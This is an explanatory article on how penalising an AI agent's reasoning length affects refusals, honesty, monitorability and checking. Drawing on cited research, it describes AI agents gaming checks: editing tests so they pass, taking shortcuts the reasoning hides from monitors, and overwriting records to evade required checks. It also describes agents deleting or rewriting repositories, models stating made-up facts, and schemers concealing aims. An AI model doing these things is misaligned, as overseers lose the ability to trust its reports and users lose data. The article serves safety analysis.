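Training an agent to compute less can also change behaviour its developer didn't mean to change, such as whether it refuses a harmful request or admits how it reached an answer. Most research on shortening reasoning wouldn't reveal such changes because, according to Zhu and Li, researchers judge the methods mainly by accuracy and token counts, usually on mathematics and programming problems.

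### Refusing harmful requests

*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models with shortened reasoning against the originals on four benchmarks, using the same prompts, settings and judge for each pair. HarmBench consists of 400 harmful requests that a model should refuse, and AgentHarm has 176 harmful tasks that require tools. FaithEval asks questions that the accompanying text can't answer, so an honest model should say that the answer isn't there. MMLU-ProX tests knowledge in 29 languages.

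The researchers tested the widest range of methods on Qwen3-8B. L1 trains a model to keep to a length stated in its prompt. One version aims for the exact length, and another treats it as a maximum. TokenSkip drops tokens from the reasoning, and "Be concise" is just an added instruction. The last row shows the researchers' own method.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmful agent tasks completed (%) | Unanswerable questions recognised (%) | Tokens per harmful request |
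|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8 | 55.5 | 75.8 | 682 |
| L1, exact length | 58.8 | 61.7 | 79.0 | 553 |
| L1, maximum length | 58.0 | 61.3 | 76.2 | 505 |
| "Be concise" | 63.0 | 52.0 | 73.4 | 880 |
| TokenSkip | 65.3 | 54.3 | 75.0 | 500 |
| Preference training | 65.0 | 55.4 | 75.0 | 648 |

The L1 models answered about 40 more of the 400 harmful requests than the original model, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The rise of about 6 points on harmful agent tasks is less certain, because the 176 tasks are variations on only 44 scenarios. The L1 models also scored 1 to 2 points higher on the multilingual test, so a developer who looked only at that result would have thought the model had improved.

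Length alone doesn't explain the loss of refusals. Responses to harmful requests were almost equally short with TokenSkip and the maximum-length version of L1, but the refusal rate was 7 percentage points higher with TokenSkip. The instruction to be concise made responses to harmful requests longer and still lowered the refusal rate.

Zeng and colleagues' tests on a second base model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, allow an even closer comparison. They tested merging, which shortens reasoning by combining the weights of different models. The original model averaged 1,378 tokens per response to harmful requests and refused 71.5% of them. Two merged models averaged 438 and 439 tokens, but one refused 75.2% of the requests and the other 64.0%. A third merged model used only 224 tokens and also refused 75.2%. Some shortening methods can clearly reduce refusals, but shorter reasoning doesn't necessarily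 make a model less safe.

Zeng and colleagues' own method, which they call alignment-aware, trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, using pairs in which the better answer is also the shorter one. On two sets of mathematics problems, it cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 19.3% with no loss of accuracy. The model's refusal rate fell by only 3.8 points, but its responses to harmful requests were only 5% shorter, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of heavy compression on those responses. The results from the second base model are better evidence. The same training cut its responses to harmful requests to 376 tokens and raised its refusal rate to 82.2%.

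A single score for efficiency can hide a loss of safety. Zeng and colleagues define one as

E = (new score ÷ old score)² × √(old length ÷ new length)

and treat any value above 1 as a net benefit. When another method pruned the reasoning of the larger model QwQ-32B-Preview, refusals fell from 64.2% to 54.2% and responses to harmful requests became about half as long. The formula gives 0.71 × 1.42, or about 1.02. It therefore counts the change as a small improvement, although the people whom the extra harmful answers might hurt gain nothing from the saved tokens. Zeng and colleagues recommend reporting the raw changes as well.

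They suggest two reasons why shortening a model's reasoning might weaken refusals. Further training may overwrite the weights that make the model refuse, or the model may need some of the lost reasoning to notice that a request is harmful. Their comparisons can't separate these explanations because none included a copy of the model that had the same further training without the pressure to be brief.

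### Honesty about hints, silence about shortcuts

In *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, Luc Feron and a co-author trained small models on mathematics problems with Arora and Zanette's reward, which penalizes length only in correct answers, and compared them with models trained without the penalty. On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, the penalty made terse refusals more common and explained refusals less common. The compliance rate changed little, and whether it rose or fell depended on the model. This suggests that a length penalty needn't weaken refusals, although the models and requests differed from those in Zeng and colleagues' tests.

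Feron and a co-author also tested whether models' written reasoning includes what influenced their answers. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When the hint made the model switch to that answer, they checked whether its written reasoning gave the hint as a reason. The more the penalty had shortened a model's reasoning, the more often the hint appeared there as a reason.

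Arora and Zanette had reported the opposite. They searched the reasoning for words such as "professor", so a model counted as honest even if it mentioned the hint and then said it would ignore it. Feron and the co-author used another model to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. When they searched for words instead, they closely reproduced Arora and Zanette's results, so the disagreement comes largely from how honesty was measured.

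Feron and the co-author estimate that the models' shift to shorter answers, which already tended to be more honest, accounts for at most 41% of the improvement under the strongest penalty. The penalized models also admitted more often to using the hint when asked afterwards. The two researchers couldn't explain either result.

The effects on honesty about what a model doesn't know are less consistent. Penalizing searches led Gul and colleagues' model to reveal which questions it couldn't answer, but length training can make a model worse at this. L1 slightly improved Qwen3-8B's recognition of unanswerable questions, but its exact-length version lowered the smaller DeepScaleR-1.5B's recognition from 51.0% to 34.6%.

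The length penalty also taught the models to take shortcuts. Feron and the co-author gave Qwen3-4B a long text containing one spelling mistake and asked how many mistakes there were. The original model checked the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. The model trained with the penalty was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had checked whole paragraphs at once. When told to work step by step, it went back to checking word by word.

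In another task, the model had to move one function out of a block of code and return the complete program. After training with the strongest penalty, it often made the change correctly but left out the rest of the code. When the experimenters reordered the program so that a later part also needed editing, the model included that part and its performance recovered. It had omitted only code that it would have copied unchanged. The model didn't mention the omission in its reasoning, and a second model reading that reasoning couldn't detect it. So a penalty can make a model more open about one influence on its answers and still lead it to take a shortcut that can't be detected from its reasoning.

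### Reasoning that an overseer can read

Developers use written reasoning to monitor agents. A monitor, usually another language model, reads it for signs that the agent is cheating or planning harm. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this a new and fragile opportunity. They argue that a model has to write out some of its reasoning, because a hard task requires more steps than it can carry out internally. It writes the rest out of habit, and a price on tokens rewards it for dropping that part.

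Suppose the billing agent can't make a test pass, so it decides to change the test instead of the program. It writes 60 tokens explaining this decision and then makes the edit. If each token subtracts 0.0001 from the reward, leaving out the explanation raises the reward by 0.006 without changing the edit. Training will favour the version without the explanation, even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. A monitor that reads the reasoning loses the clearest sign of cheating and has to detect it from the edit alone.

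In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Baker and colleagues list length penalties among the reasons models may become harder to monitor. They measure monitorability by multiplying the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches by the share of good behaviour that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that models that think longer tend to be easier to monitor. It also finds that a smaller model can sometimes match a larger one by thinking longer, and is then easier to monitor, though it uses more computation in total. A developer who minimises computing costs would therefore choose the larger model, which is harder to monitor.

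Short reasoning may also be easier for a model to manipulate. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Frontier models succeeded at most 15.4% of the time, and models succeeded less often when they reasoned for longer. OpenAI has committed not to apply training pressure directly to its frontier models' reasoning. A length penalty does put pressure on that reasoning, though on its length rather than its content.

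OpenAI's later work is less reassuring. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well they control the reasoning they do write. Better pretraining and some changes in model design made models better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning could increase their control over what they write, whereas in the earlier study it had greatly reduced that control in one small model. The researchers expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Their summary doesn't single out length penalties, but how well a model can solve problems without written reasoning determines how much text a penalty can remove.

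For example, suppose a model solves 90% of its tasks when it writes 500 tokens of reasoning and 70% when it writes none. With a penalty of 0.0002 per token, the reasoning adds 0.2 to the average reward and subtracts 0.1, so training preserves it. If a stronger model solves 85% of the tasks without writing any reasoning, the same 500 tokens add only 0.05, so training removes them. A developer who leaves the penalty unchanged as models improve may therefore end up with much less reasoning to read.

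Other pressures also make models harder to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. Reasoning can also become unreadable without any price on length. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that rewarding only correct answers does not limit how far a model's reasoning can drift from normal language. In its experiments, reasoning drifted when the model was learning to solve problems that the original model could not solve. A price on tokens would favour drift toward a private shorthand if the shorthand used fewer tokens.

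Some of the damage may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, so that a reader can better predict what the model will do. The reward doesn't involve a monitor, which avoids teaching the model to write whatever satisfies one. The stage improved monitoring for all three models it was tried on, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case through compression. A developer could add such a stage after training with a length penalty, although it might bring back some of the tokens the penalty had removed.

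### Does a price discourage hidden aims?

Penalising computation may also make models safer. Some researchers worry that a model could behave well in training only so that it can pursue an aim of its own later. Joe Carlsmith calls such models schemers in *Scheming AIs* (2023). An agent that simply wants to do its job can reason that the user wants a bug fixed, and fix it. A schemer must also work out that fixing the bug now will serve its aim later, and perhaps whether anyone is watching. Both earn the same reward for the fix, but the schemer does more computation, so the penalty should favour the honest agent. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger has made a similar argument.

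The idea draws on the speed prior, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002 as a way of ranking programs by both length and running time. In a simple version, a program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps gets a weight proportional to

2^(−ℓ) ÷ t

so doubling the running time reduces the weight as much as adding one bit to the program.

One reply is that a schemer's extra computation may be tiny. Under this formula, running 1% longer reduces a program's weight by only 1%. If the scheming program is one bit shorter, perhaps because its aim is simpler to describe, its weight doubles, which far outweighs the effect of the extra time. A schemer can reduce the extra computation further by behaving well out of habit and thinking about its aim only when something unusual happens, though it might then miss opportunities to act on that aim.

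Training with a length penalty can be more sensitive to small differences than the speed prior is. Suppose every rollout in a GRPO group is correct, the lengths have a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens, and scheming adds 30 tokens. With a fixed penalty per token, scheming then lowers a rollout's advantage by about 0.03, however small the penalty. That is far less than the random variation between rollouts, but it could still have an effect over many thousands of rollouts.

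Another objection is that speed pressure also discourages careful behaviour. Suppose a user asks the billing agent to delete old customer records. A conscientious agent considers whether the company has to keep them and whether a backup exists. An agent that obeys every deletion request needs no such reasoning, and neither does one that refuses them all. If all the deletions in training are harmless, the careful agent and the obedient one earn the same reward before the charge, so the charge favours the obedient one. The spelling test shows a milder version of this, since the penalized model learned a quicker check that was adequate less often. Hubinger has shown that, under certain assumptions, even the fastest program for a task can be deceptive.

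A price on tokens differs from a price on computation. The model does a similar amount of computation for each token it writes, whatever that computation is about, so a scheming model that can plan internally while writing ordinary text incurs no extra penalty. If it has to write the plan down, the extra tokens are penalized, but a monitor could also read them and catch it. The penalty might train the model to give up scheming or to scheme without writing anything down. The second outcome becomes more likely as models get better at reasoning internally.

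If the speed argument is right, it gives developers more reason to limit unreadable internal computation than to limit written reasoning. A smaller model does less internal computation per token, and OpenAI found that such a model can sometimes make up for its size by writing more. None of the length-penalty experiments described here tested for hidden aims, so the case for using such penalties against them remains theoretical. The shortcuts that left no trace in the written reasoning, however, were observed in a test.

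## Budgets, effort settings and required checks

A developer who doesn't want to put a price into the training reward can limit the agent's computation from outside, with a budget, an effort setting or software that controls the run. These methods still involve a price, even if nobody has written it down. For example, if an agent has a fixed amount of time for several tasks, each second it spends on one is unavailable for the others.

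The best division of a total time T among several tasks gives each task i a time tᵢ such that

vᵢ′(tᵢ) = λ for every task, with the times adding up to T

where vᵢ′ is the value that one more second would add to task i. If the values differed, moving a second from one task to another would raise the total. The common value λ is called the Lagrange multiplier, and it equals what one more second of budget would be worth. Take two tasks that both follow the earlier profile, q(t) = 1 − e^(−t/10), with a perfect answer worth 1 on the first and 3 on the second. With 43 seconds, the agent should spend 16 on the first and 27 on the second, and another second on either would add 0.02. An agent with no budget but a charge of 0.02 per second would choose the same times. Cutting the budget to 22 seconds raises the implied price to about 0.058.

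When a budget is larger than the agent can use, the implied price is zero. An agent that needs 8 tool calls and may make 20 has no reason to skip a ninth, whether or not it would be useful. Budgets and prices also fail to match when benefits arrive all at once. If a test suite gives no results until it has run for ten minutes, an agent charged by the minute will run all of it or none of it, so no price corresponds to a budget of five minutes.

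### When a limit is safer than a charge

To pick a budget that matches a given price, the developer has to know how useful computation will be on each task. Martin Weitzman, the economist behind the box game, studied what to do without that knowledge in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). His planner can set a price or a quantity, but only the producer knows the costs of production. For an agent's computation, his result becomes

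advantage of a price over a limit = σ²(s − h) ÷ 2s²

Here s is how fast the value of further computation falls as the agent does more, h is how fast its cost to others rises, and σ² is the variance of its value across tasks. A limit is better when h is greater than s.

Suppose that after an agent has used n thousand tokens, the next thousand are worth 9 − n cents on easy tasks and 13 − n on hard ones, and that the two kinds of task are equally common. If tokens always cost 7 cents per thousand, charging the agent that amount leads it to use 2,000 on easy tasks and 6,000 on hard ones, which is ideal. With a limit of 4,000 instead, it uses too many on easy tasks and too few on hard ones, losing 2 cents per task compared with the ideal. Now suppose a nearby deadline makes the cost of the next thousand rise from 1 cent at 2,000 tokens to 7 at 4,000 and 13 at 6,000. The limit then loses only 0.5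 cents per task, while still charging 7 cents loses 4.5.

The developer may want to guarantee a minimum number of checks. In the billing example, the first check gained 18 and the second 1.8, while each cost 0.03. A developer could give the agent a bonus for each check, but an agent that gained nothing else from checking would run no checks if the bonus were 0.02 and as many as it could if the bonus were 0.04. Requiring two checks avoids having to set the bonus correctly.

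The producer in Weitzman's model also responds correctly to any price the planner sets, which the trained agents in earlier sections often failed to do. A limit enforced by software works regardless of what the agent has learned. It should apply only in deployment, because Zavidnyi and colleagues' model, trained under tight caps, learned to think less even when it had more time.

### Effort settings

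An effort setting guides the model but doesn't strictly limit it. Anthropic provides a separate hard cap on output tokens. At lower effort, Claude tends to combine several operations into one tool call, make fewer calls and act without first explaining its plan. Some of this saves money without making the results worse, but Claude can also skip checks, as the warning about Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort shows. For an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic advises pairing low effort with an explicit checklist when a task has several parts.

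The same effort level can mean different amounts of thinking on different models, so Anthropic tells developers to test the levels again when they switch models. Some recent models accept a new level partway through a conversation. A company could run the billing agent at low effort while it reads code, then raise the level before the agent changes customer records.

Models often learn their effort settings through training that puts a price on tokens. According to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), the developers of the open model Inkling trained it with a cost per token that depended on the effort level. DeepSeek-V4 learned from specialist models trained with different length penalties, and Kimi K3's training penalised runs that exceeded a token budget for each problem. Users who set the effort level of such a model are choosing among behaviours learned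 under different prices. This avoids the main drawback of a single hidden price, provided users know the setting exists and pick a suitable level.

### The Claude Code case

On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort level from high to medium for many users of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company did this because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's own tests, medium was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium, and on April 7 the company restored the higher default.

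Two other faults overlapped with this one. From March 26 to April 10, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for more than an hour, so the agent continued without a record of why it had made its choices. From April 16 to 20, an instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. The instruction had shown no harm in weeks of internal testing, but in a broader set of tests run later, it lowered performance by 3% on one test.

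The best-known evidence from users is an analysis of 6,852 session logs, which found that the agent had started reading much less code before editing it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits the analysis to Stella Laurenzo. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) explains that Laurenzo filed the report on GitHub and Ben Vanik supplied the data analysis. The text is also online under Vanik's username as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), with a note that Claude produced it from Vanik's data.

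| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to files not recently read (%) |
|---|---|---|
| January 30 – February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| February 13 – March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2 |
| March 8 – March 23 | 2.0 | 33.7 |

Most of the fall came before the default changed. In the weeks beginning February 16 and 23, the agent already read only 2.8 and 3.2 files per edit. Lower effort may have contributed to the later drop to about 2, but it can't explain the earlier one. The deletion bug began after the last period in the table, and the word limits began after April 1, when the data end.

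Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team pointed to another change. When the company launched Claude Opus 4.6 on February 9, it also switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think. The timing of this switch fits better, but the model changed on the same day, and the logs come from one group of projects whose workload was growing fast. The percentages in the table also imply that the first period had only about 1,200 edits, compared with more than 14,000 in each of the others.

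A different user's complaint gives more direct evidence against adaptive thinking. Cherny read five transcripts in which every request had asked for high effort. The model had written no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts, such as a version number, while its answers after long reasoning were correct. As a temporary fix, Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off, which gives the model a fixed reasoning budget. Five transcripts are too few to show how common the problem was, but in these the model misjudged when it needed to think, even at high effort.

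### What more effort buys

A user who gets a right answer at high effort can't tell whether low effort would have been enough. Sun and colleagues compare this to paying a mechanic for a repair the customer can't judge. They ran eight models at different effort levels on mathematics, science and two sets of agent tasks. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On one programming benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost for such tasks rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the second-highest level, and its average number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4.

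Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money either. On terminal tasks that the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, it made 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and running it without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much. A price on reasoning tokens alone could push an agent toward this more expensive approach.

Models usually solved more tasks in total at higher effort, but they also failed some they had solved at a lower level. When GPT-5.6 Sol's effort was raised by one level on the terminal tasks, it solved five it had previously failed and failed eight it had previously solved. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per level, and a smaller experiment with repeated runs found such reversals about as often as chance would produce them. The reversals therefore don't show that the extra effort did harm.

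Among other changes, the agents checked their work more at higher effort. On terminal tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both its lowest and highest effort levels, verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 per run. But on a code repository cleanup task, GLM-5.2 at maximum effort did more checking than at a lower level and also rewrote the repository's history, which removed a record it had to preserve. Its lower-effort run passed.

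Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort level and retrying at the highest only if an outside check finds a failure. If a low-effort run costs a, a high-effort run costs b, and low effort succeeds with probability p, this policy costs a + (1 − p)b on average. It is cheaper than always using high effort when p is greater than a ÷ b, which is 22% if the runs cost $0.27 and $1.24. On the terminal tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 88.6% this way and 83.0% at its highest level alone, and the total cost was 17.4% lower. Some of the improvement in solve rate comes from having two attempts. The policy also needs a reliable check and a first attempt that somebody can undo, so it suits a patch in a test environment better than a change to live customer records.

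### Can an agent keep to a time?

A user can also state a budget as a length of time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave three agents 222 tasks and asked them to work on each for a full period, from about a minute to 60 hours. No software made them stop at the requested time. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of it in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. Asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times as long and Fable less than twice as long. On a smaller set of tasks, Astra finished on time in 61% of runs and Fable in 5%. When the two ran in each other's software, Astra's rate fell to 27% and Fable's to 1%. The gap narrowed but remained large, so the difference comes mainly from the models rather than the software.

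An agent that finished on time hadn't always worked for the whole time. Of 49 on-time runs on agent tasks, Astra was still changing its result or running a necessary job near the end of 11. In 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it seemed to have finished and ran a command that made it wait. For nearly two-thirds of tasks, each agent's score was the same at the longest requested time as at the shortest. If an agent is told to use all the time and finishes early, it has nothing better to do than recheck its work or wait.

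The agents were also poor at predicting how long they would take when they had no time limit. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, and most were too high. Afterwards, they could estimate the time fairly well from timestamps and similar clues in their records. Without those clues, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 5.4. An agent can't weigh the delay a check would cause if it can't predict that delay, so the surrounding software should measure the time and enforce any real deadline. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set length of time rather than finish by a deadline, so we can't tell from their results how well the agents would meet one.

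### Control by a separate program

A separate program can also decide whether to continue or stop. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), a controller assigns work to other copies of the model. In each round it updates a short summary of progress, lists possible next steps, judges which is worth the compute given the remaining budget, and sends out the work. The controller's own model calls count toward the same budget.

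That depends on the size of the budget. The table shows scores on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and behaviour. Under direct control, a single model call reads the whole history and then chooses the next step.

| Model | Calls allowed | Direct control (%) | Separate controller (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 400 | 62.7 | 56.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 1,200 | 65.3 | 67.2 |
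| GPT-5.5 | 1,200 | 63.7 | 71.5 |

The controller sometimes judged work much more accurately than the model that had produced it. On mathematical proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the controller ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 88% of the time. Ranking the proofs by the confidence stated by the copies that wrote them did so 55% of the time, hardly better than chance. The difference was smaller for other models, and almost zero for one. Dahal and colleagues changed both the controller's memory and its way of deciding, so they can't say how much each contributed.

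A much simpler controller can decide which tools an agent gets before it starts. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, begin with a list that ranks tools by how relevant they seem, and train a small program to decide how far down to go. If the only choice is to stop now or add one more tool and then stop, it should add the tool when

(expected gain in task value) ÷ (cost of the tool) ≥ λ

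Here λ is a stated price that an operator can change without retraining the agent. Like other one-step rules, this one can stop too soon when two tools are useful only together. Feng and colleagues therefore train their program to compare stopping now with the best stopping point further down the list. In simulated customer service, the program cut the number of information tools the agent received from 7 to 4.4, and the agent solved about as many tasks as before.

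Controllers can also choose which actions to check. Comparing several candidate actions at every step, as described earlier, more than doubled the cost for a gain of half a point. *SWE-VERIFIER* trains a small model to score each action the agent proposes, and asks for alternatives only when the score is low. With MiniMax-M2.7, it asked for alternatives at 3.4% of steps, and the share of solved tasks rose from 75.5% to 77.2% at 1.09 times the cost. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share rose from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost. These costs exclude running the small model. Both gains are somewhat larger than the variation between repeated runs. In a preliminary test, comparing candidates only as the agent was finishing also did better than comparing them at every step, so a simple rule about timing may provide much of the benefit.

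### Seventeen ways to require a check

Software can also prompt the agent to check its work or have another model check it. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 such designs across seven coding models on about 30 terminal tasks and 30 software repairs. Without these designs, only 6% to 14% of the turns in which an agent edited a file were followed by a recognisable check before the next edit or the end of the run.

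The table covers 13 of the designs. The gains are averages over the seven models, in percentage points, and the costs are multiples of the cost without the design. The other four designs also prompted the agent to recheck its work at the end, and gained at most 4.5 points on either set of tasks.

| Design | Gain, terminal tasks | Gain, software repairs | Cost, terminal tasks | Cost, software repairs |
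|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start (2 designs) | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 1.03–1.08 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminder during the work (3) | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.90–1.12 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Early request to recheck (1) | 4.8 | 4.1 | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| Refusal to accept the work as finished (3) | 2.1 to 6.0 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.60–1.76 | 1.48–1.56 |
| Review by a separate model (4) | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 |

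Separate review gave the best return. The reviewer was a model cheaper than six of the seven coding models. It started afresh, ran its own tests in the same workspace and reported what it found, but wasn't allowed to change the work. In two of the four designs, the coding agent's assumptions and claims also guided what the reviewer tested. In one task, an agent translated a program from COBOL, and the translation passed the agent's own tests. The reviewer then tried a calculation with a negative result, and the translated program wrote a minus sign that the original would have left out. This fits the earlier point that a second check helps most when it doesn't miss the same errors as the first.

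The effects differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. The review design that worked best on the terminal tasks raised Kimi-K2.7-Code's success on software repairs by 16.1 points but lowered GLM-5.2's by 3.4. Zhang and colleagues didn't train any of the agents with a price on checking, so nobody knows whether these designs would restore checks that such training had removed.

### Fixed rules before irreversible actions

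Selective checking depends on picking the right actions to check, and when a mistake does great harm, the selection has to be almost perfect. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 irreversible actions, 2% of them wrong, and each check costs 0.03 and has a 90% chance of catching an error. Checking every action costs 30 and catches 18 errors. Checking only the 10% that look riskiest saves 27. If each uncaught error loses 10, selective checking is better when the chosen actions include more than 85% of those 18 errors. If each loses 1,000, they have to include more than 99.85%. The coding agents that Cuadron and Gupta tested could tell right code from wrong only 53% of the time, which is far too inaccurate for choosing which actions to check.

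A fixed rule avoids this problem. For example, the software could block the billing agent from deleting records unless it confirms that a backup exists. This doesn't require estimating the agent's confidence or the exact loss, and the rule still applies if the agent learned in training to skip checks.

But most of the checks find nothing. In the example, 980 of the 1,000 actions were already right, and each check adds a delay and may raise a false alarm. If an operator has records of past errors and losses, a selective gate like the one Wang and colleagues built for remembered facts may avoid some of these checks without reducing safety. A new kind of deletion or payment has no such records, so the fixed rule is safer. Limiting the rule to irreversible actions reduces needless checks.

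A required check can also be inadequate. When reminded to verify their edits, agents nearly always ran some command, but Kimi-K2.7-Code confirmed only that a document compiled and missed forbidden word changes in it. A rule should therefore specify what to confirm, such as that a backup exists, rather than only requiring the agent to verify its work.

A required check can do damage. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, Qwen3.7-Max was told to verify its work and deleted a repository to prepare for another test. The deletion removed a file that the finished system needed, so the task failed. The same model had passed the task without the instruction. Required checks should run on a copy or with read-only access.

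If the developer also trains the agent with a penalty for tool calls, required checks should be exempt from it. Otherwise the agent gets a higher reward by deleting records in a way that doesn't trigger a required check, such as overwriting them with blanks.
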